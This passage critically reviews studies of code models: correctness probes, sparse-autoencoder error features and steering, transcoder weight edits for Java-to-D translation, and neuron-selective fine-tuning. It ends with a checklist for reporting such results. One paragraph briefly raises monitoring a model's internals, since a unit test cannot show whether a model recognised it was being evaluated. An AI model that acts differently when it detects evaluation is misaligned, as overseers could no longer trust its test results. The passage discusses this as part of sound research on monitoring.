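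The main experiment covers six models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The team trained on one benchmark and tested on another for standalone functions, and used the DevEval benchmark for functions inside real projects. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models. Its first row follows from the numbers of right and wrong programs in HumanEval and DevEval.

| Method | Standalone functions | Functions in projects |
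|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common answer | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| A separate model reading the code (CodeT5+) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Probe on the last token of the last layer | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| AutoProbe | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| o4-mini as a judge | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Vu and colleagues describe AutoProbe as the best method for code in projects, but its accuracy there is no higher than the 82% achieved by calling every program wrong. That baseline is high because the models rarely write correct programs. The probe does find some signal, since its F1 score, weighted by the number of right and wrong programs, is 0.78, compared with about 0.73 for always answering "wrong". A measure of how well it ranks correct programs above wrong ones would be more useful here than accuracy.

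On standalone functions, o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, was far more accurate than any probe. It probably benefited from being much stronger than the models whose code it judged, and perhaps from having seen HumanEval. When a function was part of a project, o4-mini had to judge it without access to the other files, which an agent could open. AutoProbe's advantage is again that it needs little computation, taking 0.6 milliseconds per program once the model has written the code.

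AutoProbe predicts security labels with an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for CodeT5+ and 0.61 for o4-mini. The labels came from two static analysis tools, Bandit and CodeQL, so anyone who has the program can run those tools and get the label directly. The low score for o4-mini may also partly reflect disagreement with the tools rather than missed vulnerabilities. Similarly, anyone who has the code can compile it instead of predicting whether it will compile.

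Probes trained on one model transferred poorly to others, even between models with the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size. Training AutoProbe on two other models instead of the one being tested lowered its F1 from 0.77 to 0.52 on Code Llama, from 0.78 to 0.68 on Magicoder and from 0.73 to 0.66 on DeepSeek Coder. This is unsurprising, because separately trained networks need not store a property along the same direction.

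Transfer to a new programming language looked better, with an average F1 of 0.80 across eight languages. That experiment left one language out of the training data, but the benchmark has the same problems in every language, so a probe can learn which problems the model tends to fail in Java and predict failure on them in Python. Leaving out problems as well as languages would remove this advantage.

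### Alarms and selective steering

The features that Tahimic and Cheng found with a sparse autoencoder also predict correctness, but they do so before the model writes any code, so an early warning could save the computation needed to generate a bad program. The error feature had an F1 of 0.821, while the feature they chose to flag problems the model would get right had an F1 of only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents errors but not correctness.

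F1 depends heavily on how common the flagged class is. If a share q of the programs belongs to that class, flagging everything has a precision of q and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

| Model | Class | Share of programs | Feature's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | wrong | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Base | right | 29.9% | 0.504 | 0.460 |
| Instruction-tuned | wrong | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.762 |

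By this measure, the feature that Tahimic and Cheng dismiss as a failure is the more informative of the two in the base model. The two features also ranked programs about equally well, so there is little evidence of an asymmetry. The error feature's F1 rose to 0.986 when the team raised the sampling temperature to 1.4, which they take as a sign of robust detection. If 97% of the programs were wrong at that temperature, flagging all of them would give the same score.

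Because steering fixed 4.04% of wrong programs and broke 14.66% of right ones, Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the error feature raises an alarm. This helps only if enough of the alarms are correct. With a share a of correct alarms, steering fixes more than it breaks when

4.04a > 14.66(1 − a)

which requires a to be above 78.4%. The feature's alarms are correct 70.3% of the time, and it flags about 98% of all problems, so steering only on its alarms would be little better than steering every time.

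Someone with tests could steer the model only after its program fails, and so never break a working one. But they could instead draw another sample or show the model the error message, and the study doesn't compare steering with either method.

The study also recommends putting test examples in prompts instead of long descriptions, because steering the model towards correct code increased the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points. This is indirect evidence that the advice works. Researchers could test it directly, without access to the model's activations, by removing the tests from some prompts and the descriptions from others, then counting how many programs pass.

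### Editing a model's knowledge of D

In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) made permanent changes to a model's weights. They had CodeLlama-7B translate 600 Java functions into D, a less common language, and ran ten unit tests on each translation. Many failures came from a few recurring mistakes, such as omitting the explicit conversion, `cast(int)`, that D requires to store a string's length in an `int` variable.

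The team replaced the feed-forward part of layer 19 with a transcoder of 16,384 features, then edited the matrix W that turns features into the layer's output. The edit needs two vectors. The first, k, holds the feature activations at the end of the Java snippet, such as `str.length`, averaged over different preceding texts. The second, v, is an output for the layer that makes the model write the corrected D code, which the team finds by optimisation. The new matrix is

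W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v, so the layer produces the desired output for this snippet. C describes how features vary together in ordinary code and helps limit the effect on other inputs. The team changed only the columns of W that belong to features active in k, 69 in all for the four mistakes it targeted.

Xue and colleagues also tried updating only the inactive features. This had almost no effect, which they take as evidence that the active features carry the relevant knowledge. For the edited snippet, however, this result was guaranteed, because an inactive feature has a value of zero in k and changing its column cannot alter the output.

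| Method | Passing before | Passing after | Targeted errors fixed | Working translations broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder edit | 58.3% | 64.0% | 46 of 140 | 24 of 350 |
| Examples in the prompt | 57.5% | 61.3% | 17 of 141 | 9 of 345 |
| LoRA | 57.5% | 60.3% | 41 of 141 | 36 of 345 |
| ROME | 57.5% | 57.3% | 42 of 141 | 56 of 345 |

LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices. ROME makes the same kind of update as the transcoder edit, but to ordinary neurons. The study's main claim is an improvement from 57.5% to 64.0%, or 39 translations. Five of those came from inserting the transcoder before any editing, and the other 34 came from the edit.

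The prompt method gave the model an error message and a corrected translation, and required no access to its weights. It gained 23 translations and broke fewer working ones than the edit did. The edit's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. The team took its corrections from failures in the benchmark and tried eight activation thresholds on the same 600 functions. The results ranged from 61.5% to 64.0% and averaged 62.3%, which is 3.9 points above the edited model's starting point. Prompting gained 3.8 points. A fair comparison would require choosing the threshold on some functions and measuring the gain on others.

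The table does not include an obvious alternative, an agent that compiles its translation and reads the compiler's messages. One of the most common messages gives the correction, `cast(int)x`, so the agent could often repair the mistake at once.

The edit's advantages are that it lasts without lengthening every prompt and that it left the share of HumanEval problems the model solved unchanged at 29.3%, whereas ROME lowered its model's share from 28.7% to 26.8%. Transcoder features were also easier to interpret than neurons. In a blind comparison, Xue and colleagues found a clear pattern in the strongest activations of 33 out of 50 features, but only 4 out of 50 neurons. They present the method as a way to study editing, not as a practical tool for large updates, and they did not test what happens after many edits.

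### Fine-tuning selected neurons

Yin and colleagues used the language-specific neurons they had identified to decide which parts of Llama-3.1-8B to train. After this training for Python, the model solved 46% of the Python test problems with three attempts at each, compared with 42% after LoRA and 36% before training.

The test problems come from *McEval* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 programming languages with "nearly 50 samples" per language for writing code. All the scores that Yin and colleagues report are even percentages, which fits a set of 50 problems. So 46% and 42% are 23 and 21 problems, a difference of two. Each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. For C++, the neuron method was ahead by one problem, and for JavaScript, LoRA was ahead by four, at 52% to 44%. These results don't show that either method is better at teaching the target language.

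The evidence about forgetting is somewhat stronger because it combines more tests. In the languages that the team was not training for, scores fell by an average of 7.0% of their original value with LoRA and 2.6% with the neuron method. Original scores were around 45%, so the difference is about two percentage points, or one problem per language. The team also trained each model only once, and another random seed could change the results by as much.

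It also isn't clear whether the choice of neurons matters. The neuron method changed between 0.03% and 0.48% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.53% for LoRA, and a smaller update may disturb the model less whichever neurons it changes. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this.

Anyone who repeats the experiment will also have to decide which weights to train. Yin and colleagues describe unfreezing whole modules that contain the chosen neurons, but a single feed-forward matrix holds about 0.7% of the model's parameters, more than they report training in total. The reported shares fit a method that trains two vectors of 4,096 weights for each neuron. For Python, 4,656 neurons with 8,192 weights each come to about 38 million weights, or 0.48% of the model's parameters.

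### Larger models and longer tasks

The largest model in these studies of code is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Yin and colleagues used to locate neurons but not for fine-tuning. The correctness probes cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, the editing study one of 7 billion and the steering study one of 2 billion. Most of the programs are short functions. AutoProbe's transfer results show that a probe for one model can fail on another of the same shape, so there is no basis for applying these numbers to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A new version of the same model also needs a new check. For example, Tahimic and Cheng's steering fixed 4.04% of wrong programs before instruction tuning and 2.93% after it.

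Probing agents raises further problems. A probe for short functions can learn from thousands of labelled programs because each one takes seconds to write and test. For an agent that works on a repository for hours, every label requires a complete run. The final hidden state would also have to reflect the whole run, and even files the agent never opened. Agents usually run tests themselves, so a probe would have to predict success better than the result of the agent's last test run, which is already in the log.

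Developers of closed models can study their own systems, and could use internal measurements to monitor a model while it works. Monitoring is a more natural use for these measurements than predicting test results, because a unit test can't show whether a model recognised that it was being evaluated. But errors in monitoring are harder to count, since there is often no independent record of the right answer.

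### Reporting an internal finding beside a score

A study that presents an internal finding together with a benchmark score should let readers check the following.

1. Which model version, layer, token position and threshold did the researchers use, and did they choose them on data separate from the test set?
2. How many problems does each percentage represent? Several programs for one problem do not count as several problems.
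3. What would a constant answer score? For F1 and accuracy, this depends on the share of right programs, so the report should state that share.
4. How well do the cheapest outside methods do on the same items? These include token probabilities, a judge model, a better prompt, another sample, and running the compiler or tests where they exist.
5. What happens with random neurons, features or directions of the same number and size, over many draws?
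6. If the researchers changed the model, how many outputs did they fix and how many did they break, compared with the same architecture before the change?
7. Does the result hold for new problems, and for a second model if the claim is about models in general?
8. Does the evidence show that the information is present, that changing it alters the output, or that the model relies on it in normal use?
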